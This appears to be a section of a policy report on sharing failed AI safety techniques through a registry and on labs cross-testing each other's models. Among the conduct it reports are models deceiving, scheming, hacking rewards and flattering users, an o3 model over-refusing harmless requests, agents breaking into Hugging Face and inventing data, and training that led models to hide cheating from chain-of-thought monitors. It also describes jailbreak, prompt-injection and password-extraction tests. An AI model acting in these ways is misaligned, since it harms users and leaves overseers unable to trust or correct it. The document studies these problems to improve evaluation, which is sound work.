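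Registration can also change what researchers report from the trials they do publish. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). The public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers who used it had to state their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which their researchers might once have presented as the main result.

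The study compared two periods, and more than registration changed between them. Patients in later trials probably received better standard care, which leaves less room for a new drug to help. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither the use of placebos nor industry sponsorship explained the fall. Registration probably caused part of it, but how much cannot be determined from this comparison.

AI safety researchers can also choose which outcomes to report. If a lab tries a useless technique and checks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of improving by luck, the chance that at least one improves is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

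Other parts of the medical model don't transfer well to AI labs. A company can name a failed drug because patents protect it, while a lab mostly relies on secrecy to protect a training technique. Medicine also has ways to enforce registration. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and in 2005 leading journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials. Nobody has similar power over a lab that quietly drops a technique.

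### When one failure ends the search

Suppose a technique works, but a trial at any one lab has only a 0.6 probability of detecting this, since the trial may be too small or the lab may set the technique up badly. If three labs try it separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 0.064. If the other labs instead give up whenever the first reports a failure, the probability of missing it is 0.4, more than six times as high.

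However, labs that run separate trials waste effort on techniques that really don't work. The next table assumes that labs consider 100 techniques, of which 10 work, and that no trial makes a useless technique look good. Labs that share results take turns trying each technique and stop after the first success.

| Rule | Working techniques found, out of 10 | Trials run |
|---|---|---|
| Share results, stop after one failure | 6.0 | 100 |
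| Share results, stop after two failures | 8.4 | 194 |
| Share results, stop after three failures | 9.4 | 286 |
| Share nothing, all three labs try everything | 9.4 | 300 |

If three labs keep trying, sharing does not reduce the total number of techniques they find here. Three labs that share nothing find the same total, but each ends up with only about six because it never hears of the others' successes.

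But waiting for a second failure before abandoning a technique requires about 39 extra trials for each additional working technique found, and waiting for a third requires about 95. If a trial takes one researcher a week, 95 trials are nearly two years of work. A technique that made models reliably honest would be worth far more than that, but a slightly better spam filter would not.

The table probably overstates the benefit of repeated trials, because some techniques are hard for every lab to test. If a trial detects half of the working techniques with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the average probability is still 0.6, but three labs together find only 8.3 of the 10 on average.

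Trials can also produce false successes. If each trial of a useless technique has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed, labs that try each one up to three times will accept about 13 of the 90 useless techniques, more than the number of working ones they find. Labs need to repeat successful trials too before relying on the results.

*Quick thoughts* notes that a registry could lead researchers to anchor on what others were doing, or could keep them from all starting with the same bad idea. The arithmetic suggests that which effect occurs depends largely on how readers treat a single failure.

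### Why sharing less can sometimes help a group

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied the same problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using computer simulations of a model he adapted from economics.

1. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse.
2. Each researcher uses whichever method currently seems better, and records how often it succeeds.
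3. Researchers see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.
4. They repeat this over many rounds.

Only people who use the new method produce evidence about it. If bad luck makes everyone pessimistic at the same time, they all return to the old method and never discover their mistake. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbours settled on the better method more often, but more slowly, than groups in which everyone heard from everyone.

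An example with invented numbers shows why. Three labs know that an old technique works 50% of the time. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that a new technique works 60% of the time, and a 40% chance that it works only 40% of the time. The new technique actually works 60% of the time. Each lab tests it 10 times, and a lab that sees four or fewer successes concludes that it is probably worse than the old one and stops using it. Working alone, each lab has about a 17% chance of stopping, and the chance that all three stop is about 0.5%. If the labs pool their 30 results, they all reach the same conclusion, and the chance that they all stop is about 10%. Pooling makes each lab less likely to give up on the better technique but makes it about twenty times as likely that all three do, so in the common-cause model p falls and β rises.

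In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman showed that stubborn researchers can protect a group from abandoning a good method too early, as limited communication does. Combining the two did harm, because people then held on to bad methods for too long. He used stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger of giving up too early. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren did not persuade their colleagues that a bacterium causes most ulcers until the 1980s.

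That history is weaker evidence than it looks. *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease and Its Relevance for Network Epistemology* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analyses the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concludes that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial explanation.

The simulations have critics too. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the model's settings and found that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, they run few tests per round, and the two methods are almost equally good. On easier problems, full sharing is about as reliable and much faster. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja, 2020) changed other assumptions, for instance by making researchers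 slower to switch methods, and found that the results varied greatly with the conditions.

Frontier labs meet some of the conditions for Zollman's effect, since there are only a few labs and the benefit of a safety technique is often small and hard to measure. But a lab that can run thousands of tests is much less likely to be misled by chance results, and it can pay someone to keep testing a technique it doubts, which nobody in Zollman's model does. His results are a reason to let labs finish their own trials before they hear about a rival's failure, but not to keep failures secret permanently.

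### An entry for Google's accidental penalty

Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning is a good test of what a registry entry should contain. Google didn't intend it as a safety technique, but another lab could easily try it as one to discourage cheating. The registry could hold a coarse version of the entry and a full version with the figures that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

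| Field | Full version | Coarse version |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Penalty for writing about cheating in the chain of thought | Penalty on signs of an unwanted behaviour |
| Setting | One small training run, not part of a production model; the grader could see the reasoning by accident | One small training run |
| Result | Hacking-related words down 61%; solution characteristics associated with hacking up 26%; hacks that the reasoning did not mention up from 11.2% to 36.4% | The signs became rarer, but the behaviour did not |
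| Comparison | A similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning; talk of hacking stayed roughly constant | A similar run without the penalty; the signs did not become rarer |
| Verdict | Made monitoring worse | Made monitoring worse |
| Still untested | Larger runs, deliberate penalties, penalties on the final answer | Larger runs and other penalties |
| Related results | OpenAI's published warning; Anthropic's accidental exposures | Two other labs have relevant evidence |

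The full version should also combine the figures, because the separate percentages are easy to misread. If the characteristics of the solutions reliably show how often the model cheated, hacks it didn't mention became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), while hacks it did mention became only about a tenth less common.

The field for untested questions matters because experts disagree about how far the result extends. thezvi thinks training practices like those at the leading labs have not, so far, put enough pressure on models' reasoning to meaningfully damage monitoring. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* includes a guess that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because of indirect pressure. On this view, a model that does not sharply separate its private reasoning from its answers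 may learn to tidy up both when the lab trains only the answers. An entry that recorded only "do not penalise reasoning" would draw attention away from that possibility.

The coarse version hides the technique fairly well and still suggests a useful check. A recipient can examine whether each penalty it uses reduced the behaviour itself or only its visible signs. But without the full details, a recipient may not be able to tell how far the result applies, and may stop using penalties of every kind, including some that work.

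The full version is clearly better for this failure, because Google had already decided to publish, and Dragan and Popa used the run to explain why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A coarse entry would suit a lab that had tried an unpublished technique and still hoped to fix it.

### Filing plans before the results are known

The FDA's list worked because companies had to register each trial before they knew its result. A lab could likewise file a short plan with the registry's keeper, such as a government institute, that names the technique, the measure it will be judged by and the result that would count as failure. A lab that does not want to reveal the technique yet could file only a digital fingerprint of the plan, like those used in double-blind tests, and hand over the plan later.

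The keeper can then count the plans that remain sealed. If a lab opens 20 of its 30 plans and reports 20 successes, readers can guess that most of the other 10 failed.

Researchers may try dozens of variations in a week, and few would file a plan for each. The duty to file a plan should therefore cover only trials that decide whether the lab adopts or drops a technique. A lab could still avoid reporting a failure by calling the trial exploratory, so an evaluator with access to the lab's records would have to check a sample of those records.

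*Quick thoughts* warns that registration must not commit researchers to publishing dangerous results, and that others may learn too much even from a missing result. A lab should therefore promise its result only to the keeper, who can publish yearly totals without identifying the plans that produced nothing.

### When to release a failure, and how many trials to wait for

When a technique has made a model more dangerous, the keeper should send that result to other labs at once, in coarse form if necessary, because they may already be using the technique.

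If a technique didn't help but did no harm, the keeper can delay sharing the result. The keeper knows which other labs have filed plans to test the same technique, and can wait until they finish, or for six months at most. The delay means some work is duplicated, but the labs reach their conclusions separately, and the keeper can combine the results into one entry that does not show which lab found what.

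Two separate failures would be a sensible minimum for listing a technique as unsuccessful in the registry. If nobody runs a second trial within the six months, the keeper can release the first result and label it as a single result. Trials should count as separate only if different people ran them, with their own code and test data. The two SAE studies share authors, so they would not clearly count as separate.

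The number of trials matters less than whether they could have detected success. Suppose a technique has a 30% chance of working. After one failure in a trial that detects working techniques 60% of the time, the chance is still about 15%. After a failure in a hasty trial that detects them only 10% of the time, it is about 28%, so readers have learned almost nothing. A lab can check whether a trial is able to detect success by running it on a technique already known to work. If the trial misses that too, the trial is faulty. A similar check on a sample known to contain the ulcer bacterium would probably have exposed the problem with Palmer's stain.

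Entries also need dates and a way to revise them, since a later test can change what an old result means. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its chain of thought shows, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. A lab that had found no problem with that model's reasoning would have to revise its entry.

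### Who may read the entries

Everyone should be able to read entries about published techniques, because the names reveal nothing secret. Unpublished techniques need more care, so the keeper could make those entries available only through a look-up service.

A lab that wants to try a technique files its plan, and the keeper searches for earlier attempts. The lab then runs its own trial, and afterwards the keeper tells it whether another lab got a similar result. Only a lab that has already thought of a technique can learn that it failed elsewhere, so the answer reveals very little about other labs' methods. The keeper warns the lab before the trial if the technique has proved dangerous or would be extremely expensive to repeat.

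This service could also lead labs to retry techniques they had abandoned. If lab B succeeds with a technique that failed at lab A, the keeper can tell lab A that someone has made it work, without saying who or how. Lab A may then try again with its own fix.

Matching plans to entries would take expert judgement, because labs often use different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. A lab could also file invented plans to find out what had failed at rival labs. Requiring labs to complete a trial before they get most answers would make this laborious, and the keeper could refuse labs that look up results but never file any.

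AI systems that do safety research will soon produce failed attempts far faster than people can write them up or read about them. Anthropic has built systems that devise and test alignment methods. On ten alignment failures, their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Such systems could also file registry entries themselves and read thousands of others. Automation makes trials easier to run, which strengthens the case for repeating a failed technique before giving up on it. But if every lab's automated researchers read the same registry and reason in similar ways, they may all drop the same idea at the same time. Each lab could reduce this risk by having some of its researchers, human or automated, work without access to the registry.

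## Having labs test each other's models

A registry contains only the failures that labs notice in their own work. In cross-testing, one lab runs its safety tests on a rival's model, so the evidence comes from people who did not build the model. The developer learns how its model behaved and can look for a fix, and neither lab has to describe how it trains its models. But a lab's tests are part of its method, and cross-testing can reveal them to the other lab.

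### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published the results on 27 August. Both companies have long since replaced those models, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence of how well cross-testing works.

Each lab tested the other's models through the public API, which outside developers use to connect their programs to a model, rather than through finished products such as ChatGPT. Both labs relaxed some of the filters around their models that would have interfered with the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic ran the same tests on its own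 Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) ran its tests on the same six models.

Anthropic did most of its testing with an automated auditor, which worked as follows.

1. Researchers wrote 250 seed prompts, each describing a situation to explore. In one, a financial firm is about to order its AI adviser to push risky funds on every client.
2. The auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that does not refuse harmful requests, turned each prompt into a detailed scenario. It played the user and invented the results of any tools the tested model tried to use.
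3. The auditor and the tested model held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns, 16 for each side, and another 250 of 80 turns.
4. Claude Opus 4 scored every conversation for behaviours such as flattery or helping with a crime. It did not know which model it was judging, unless the model gave its own name.
5. Researchers read Claude's summaries and checked some of the conversations themselves.

### What each lab found

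Anthropic found no model from either company to be severely misaligned, but every model did something worrying in the simulations. o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with serious crimes, and a direct request was usually enough. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 put a 68-year-old retired widow, who had said she was worried about volatility, into leveraged funds and cryptocurrency to raise the firm's fees.

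Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to encourage users who seemed delusional. They usually pushed back at first but gave in after a few turns. o3 had the opposite fault and refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

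OpenAI concentrated on other subjects.

| Subject | What the test did | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction conflicts | Tried to extract a password that the model had orders to keep secret | Both scored a perfect 1.000, as did o3 |
| Instruction conflicts | Had a user coax the model, over several turns, into breaking its instructions | Slightly better than o3, and well ahead of the other OpenAI models |
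| Jailbreaks | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Robust on the whole, with slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini |
| Invented facts | Asked for facts without allowing a web search | Refused up to 70% of questions, and so invented less |
| Scheming | Ran 13 simulated tasks with conflicting goals, 100 times each | Sonnet 4 and o3 were among the best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

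Claude's caution about facts meant that it also gave fewer correct answers. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more invented ones. In a general quiz, o3 and Claude had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so Claude made fewer mistakes only because it answered less often. On music and entertainment, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions and got only a quarter of the rest right.

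One of OpenAI's smaller tests is the most relevant to methodological independence. OpenAI told each model to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer, then tried to talk it into revealing it. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, but they failed in different ways. o3 tended to give in to appeals to authority or kindness, such as a request on behalf of a blind student, while Sonnet resisted them. Sonnet tended to accept claims that the rules had just changed, while o3 ignored them. A calm message from a supposed fellow tutor, who asked for the full solution to evaluate the model's teaching, fooled all but one of the seven models, which suggests that even models with mostly separate weaknesses can share a few.

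### How much the scores mean

Both labs warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out every test that depends on reading that reasoning. It also ran its Claude models with extended reasoning switched off, while OpenAI usually tested the same models with it on.

Anthropic had built its tools for Claude. They passed commands to the models as plain text instead of through the channel that OpenAI's models normally used, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the tools in about 6% of conversations. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in how well the models could work with Anthropic's set-up, which discarded their hidden reasoning between turns. They also call the automated auditor's absolute scores meaningless,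 because the scores depend on which 250 situations the researchers chose, so only clear differences between models are informative.

Automatic graders also made mistakes. OpenAI's staff read the jailbreak results by hand and concluded that grading errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked tactful ones as failures, and Claude refused tactfully more often. Anthropic's judge could have erred in Claude's favour, because Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges prefer models that make mistakes like their own, even when the models' names are hidden.

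Even Anthropic's own tools gave conflicting results on o3. A second auditing tool, which chose its own lines of attack and ran 50 times on each model, found o3 no better than the Claude models at resisting misuse. A developer that received only one of these results could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The choice of tests also creates a bias that a better grader would not remove. OpenAI's testers found the instruction-conflict prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then ran them on Claude. They developed almost all the scheming tests against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind. Tests like these mostly show whether a rival's model shares a weakness the tester has already found in its own models. They can easily miss weaknesses that only the rival's model has, so a good score is weak evidence that the model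 is safe.

The same bias makes these tests useful for estimating β, the share of failures common to all the labs. The scheming tests targeted OpenAI's models, but the two companies' results were almost the same, which suggests that the weaknesses were not unique to OpenAI. A spring 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models also found shared weaknesses. Techniques that beat the most secure models often worked on other companies' models too, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

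### What the labs learned from each other

Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. They supported OpenAI's finding that its reasoning models behaved best, and the weaknesses they revealed were generally ones OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI welcomed tests on subjects it didn't usually cover, such as whether a model would report its employer's wrongdoing to the press. Anthropic was grateful for "new evidence" about its models and said that testing OpenAI's models had shown it how to improve its own tools.

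In these reflections, neither lab named a specific flaw that its own tests had missed. Finding such flaws is the main purpose of cross-testing, and although the exchange may have revealed some, there is little public evidence that it did. Anthropic measured less misuse and somewhat less sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported similar gains for GPT-5. But both models existed within about two months of the tests, which is probably too soon for the exchange to have contributed much to these improvements.

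OpenAI observed that when o3 planned to lie, its reasoning typically included the plan, while Opus 4's reasoning often avoided any language associated with deception, even when the model was deceiving. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would therefore have had more trouble with Opus 4. This should have interested Anthropic, though it is unclear whether Anthropic already knew it. OpenAI was well placed to notice the difference because it was used to a model whose reasoning usually revealed planned lies.

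There is no public evidence that either lab changed how it trains models because of the other's techniques. But comparing results could still make their models more alike. *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing* reports that Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI suggested the best approach to uncertain facts was probably between the two labs' approaches, with OpenAI's models refusing to answer more often and Anthropic's less often. That may be good advice, but if both labs followed it, they would move towards the same target without either revealing a technique.

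Tests are more likely to spread than training techniques. OpenAI wanted more standard software for running such evaluations. Anthropic was already publishing its sabotage test, its blackmail scenarios and its automated auditor for others to use. Bowman and colleagues expected coordinated exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising, and thought publishing the tools would reach more developers. But if many labs adopt the same tools, they may all overlook the same flaws.

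### Why a similar test adds less

Suppose that each of two labs has a suite of tests that misses a given flaw with probability m. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Suppose each suite misses a flaw 30% of the time (m = 0.3). If the two suites miss flaws independently, ρ is 0 and both miss the flaw 9% of the time. If ρ is 0.5, both miss it 19.5% of the time (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21). Adding a second suite therefore prevents 21 percentage points of misses if it is independent, but 10.5 if ρ is 0.5. The benefit is always proportional to 1 − ρ, so a suite with a correlation of 0.5 prevents half as many misses as an independent suite of the same quality.

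If a lab aims its tests at what the other lab tends to overlook, the two suites can be less likely to both miss a flaw than if their misses were independent. With a correlation of −0.2 between their misses, both suites would miss the flaw only 4.8% of the time. To aim its tests this way, the lab needs to know roughly which subjects the other lab covers, but not its questions.

The formula also shows when a published tool does harm. If both labs replace their own suites with the same one, a flaw escapes whenever that suite misses it. To catch more flaws than two independent suites, the shared suite must miss fewer than 9% of them. If the two suites' misses have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold rises to 19.5%. Labs whose tests are already similar therefore lose little by sharing. A lab that adds the published tool to its own tests loses no coverage, though a busy team may be tempted to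 let its own tests lapse.

Nobody has published the correlation between the test suites that Anthropic and OpenAI used. The suites covered mostly different subjects, which is encouraging. Their scheming tests may have been more alike, since OpenAI built its tests with Apollo Research, and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn also helped to arrange the exchange.

The labs could measure the correlation between their misses by having a third party train deliberate flaws into test models. If there are 100 flaws and each lab misses 30, two independent test suites should both miss about nine of the same flaws, while suites with a correlation of 0.5 should both miss about 20. That difference is usually large enough to detect. But the planted flaws need to resemble natural ones, and nobody can be sure that they do.

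### The agreement that the labs nearly signed

Follow-up tests depend on the two companies staying on good terms, because a dispute about something else can end a tester's access. Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access following a dispute over its terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both companies said that this had nothing to do with the tests.

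A contract could prevent that. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed a legally binding agreement. Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* said the negotiations were still under way. In a fuller account of the same story, the Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* reported that the companies and their lawyers had worked on the deal earlier in the year. It cited a person familiar with the talks who did not know whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment.

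*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats a claim, from coverage summarised on a podcast, that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The claim is second-hand and appears in an article of investment advice, so it may be wrong. There is no public evidence that the companies signed the deal.

The draft contract between OpenAI and Anthropic would have given each lab API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, according to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. A lab hardly needs a contract to test a public model. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, working with another company, have tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on scenarios that force a choice between competing principles. They generated more than 300,000 such scenarios, and the models often responded very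 differently. A contract can add relaxed filters, access that the developer cannot withdraw at will, and a duty to tell the developer about serious faults.

Each side would also have promised not to retain the other's data. This protects the developer against distillation. It could also protect the tester, because the developer can log every question sent through its API. The published accounts do not specify whether "data" covers questions as well as answers. If everything were deleted, nobody could later check a disputed result or compare this year's failures with last year's to see whether the labs had become more alike.

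The idea has gained supporters since the break-ins. Elon Musk proposed in September that rival labs review each other's models before release, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", as Ehsan reports. The Standards Authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would be an obvious place to organise it, but accounts of the plan so far mention only outside testing and accredited auditors, not labs testing each other's models.

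Antitrust law is probably not the main obstacle. Still, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The exemption would probably cover a finding that a rival's model sabotages its monitors, but not one that it flatters its users.

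### An outsider who tests everyone

A single outsider could instead run the same tests on every lab's models. The security startup Gray Swan launched such a comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in early December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8%.

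The ranking of the models changes with the subject tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the weakest model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The ranking also depends on the tester. The non-profit Center for AI Safety published a measure of cheating, CheatBench, in October. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, cheating 11% of the time, and the runner-up, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have scored 39% or worse, yet OpenAI leads Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have improved since then, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out only in November. The two suites may also count different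 things as cheating, and their rates for Opus 5.5, which both groups tested, differ nearly threefold. A lab that chose its safeguards based on one of these rankings would be relying on that tester's definition of cheating.

An outside tester has big practical advantages over labs testing one another. If six labs all tested one another, each would have to adapt its test suite to five rivals' models, for 30 adaptations in total. One outsider would need only six. It can also repeat the same tests on every new model, and it has no competing model to sell. Concordia AI, for example, does similar work with a monitoring platform that covers models from 15 developers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

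Independence from the labs is a matter of degree, though. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, but it developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes models. Nvidia's model did poorly, which suggests that the partnership did not lead to lenient treatment. Nick Winter of Gray Swan, quoted in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, argued that evidence about AI systems should be open to verification and challenge. Openness makes mistakes easier to find, but publishing more of a test also makes it easier for developers to train for it.

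Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Such a race would give every lab the same target and lower p, the chance that each lab's method fails, at least for the behaviours on the list. Cross-testing is less efficient and its results are harder to compare between labs, but it brings in tests that a common ranking would leave out. It makes most sense for an outsider to track known dangers across all the labs while rivals look for new ones.

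### Whether a rival would test fairly

A lab testing a rival's models has a reason to exaggerate their faults, since bad publicity for the rival can bring it customers. It also has a reason to overlook them, because the rival will soon test its models in return. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs could end up certifying each other, which would keep smaller competitors out without making anything much safer.

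The labs were more generous than hostile to each other in the 2025 exchange. Anthropic rated o3 as high as its own models or higher, and OpenAI looked for and found grading errors that had counted against Claude. They also showed each other their results before publishing. However, both wanted to demonstrate that rivals could cooperate, and neither risked losing a product launch. The exchange is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if a test could delay a release worth billions of dollars.

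Involving more than two labs can make it harder for them to trade favours. If Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, OpenAI tested Google's and Google tested Anthropic's, no lab would be examining its own examiner. Planting flaws in models can also help check the testers. A tester that fails to report planted flaws its tools normally find is being careless or lenient. If a tester reports serious flaws in a model that a neutral body has already examined closely and found sound, its other accusations should be rechecked.

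Fear of lawsuits may discourage labs from cross-testing more than fear of unfair tests does. Musk has argued that a lab that released a model after a rival's warning would face enormous liability. That would make warnings hard to ignore, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise the lab against taking part. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly cannot stay voluntary. The 2025 exchange shows that labs will sometimes volunteer, though it produced no warning serious enough to stop a release. A law could keep a rival's report out of court if the developer promptly investigated and recorded what it did, but allow the report as evidence if the developer ignored it.

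### Whether testing public models comes too late

By the time Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings, GPT-5 had replaced some of the models they described. More importantly, a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies later paused some training after agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet. Mint reports that another OpenAI agent used an exposed key to fetch data during training and made the data up when that failed. The 2026 draft agreement would not have allowed tests on any of these systems before release.

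Tests of public models cannot serve as a check before release, but they are still useful. Public models reach the most people, and a weakness in one often persists in its successor. The results can also help labs that have not yet made the same mistake to avoid it.

For stronger checks, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. All four rely on deep and secure access to non-public information, which a lab would be less willing to give to a competitor than to anyone else. A lab could, however, send its tests to a go-between to run on the rival's unreleased model, so the tests would still come from a competitor with a different view of what can go wrong. A double-blind evaluation would suit question-and-answer tests, and embedded evaluators could run tests that involve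 agents or training records.

### Whether a lab would train against its rival's test

A developer that sees a rival's test questions can train its model to pass. In 2025 testers sent their questions through the developer's API, and both reports then printed examples. OpenAI published the message that nearly every model had failed to resist in the tutoring test, so any lab can now train its model against that exact wording.

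A developer can reasonably fix the specific failures a tester shows it if it also fixes the underlying problem. The tester can check this by withholding some questions. Suppose a model fails 20% of both the shared and the withheld questions. After retraining, it fails 2% of the shared questions, an improvement of 18 percentage points, and 15% of the withheld ones, an improvement of only 5. Less than a third of the apparent improvement carries over to the withheld questions, so the developer should report the 5-point improvement.

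Reserve questions share the blind spots of the suite they come from, so a lab should also keep its own tests, written without reference to its rival's.

### Terms for a cross-testing agreement

Two or more labs could build an agreement around the following terms.

1. The agreement covers public models directly and unreleased models through a go-between. The labs repeat the tests whenever one of them releases a substantially more capable model.
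2. Testers get accounts that an unrelated commercial dispute cannot close. The developer relaxes the filters that would block the tests, and gives testers the model's reasoning or lets a go-between read it for them.
3. The developer may cap the number of answers to make distillation harder. If the counts of conversations in 2025 apply to each model, Anthropic's main audit needed about 26,000 answers per model, so a cap somewhat above that would leave room for serious work.
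4. Before the scored tests begin, the developer checks that its model can use the tester's tools. This would have caught many of the errors that OpenAI's models made in 2025.
5. The tester lodges its list of tests with a neutral custodian in advance, so it cannot later drop the ones that embarrass either side. It designs at least a third of them for the rival's model, not for weaknesses it has found in its own.
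6. Both labs delete each other's questions and answers after an agreed period. The custodian keeps a sealed copy for disputes and for measuring whether the labs' failures are converging.
7. The tester reports an urgent danger within a day, and other findings within a month. The developer receives a description of what its model did and a few examples, but not the whole test or the tester's own safeguards.
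8. People read a sample of the conversations that the automatic grader marked as failures, and a sample of those it marked as passes. They include staff from both labs.
9. The developer may correct factual errors before publication and remove details that would help an attacker. It may not veto the conclusions.
10. The developer does not train on the tester's questions. After a repair, the tester runs its reserve questions and the labs publish both scores.
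11. Once a year the custodian gives both labs models with planted flaws and publishes how many each lab missed and how many both missed. If the overlap grows, the labs write new tests separately before they exchange any more.
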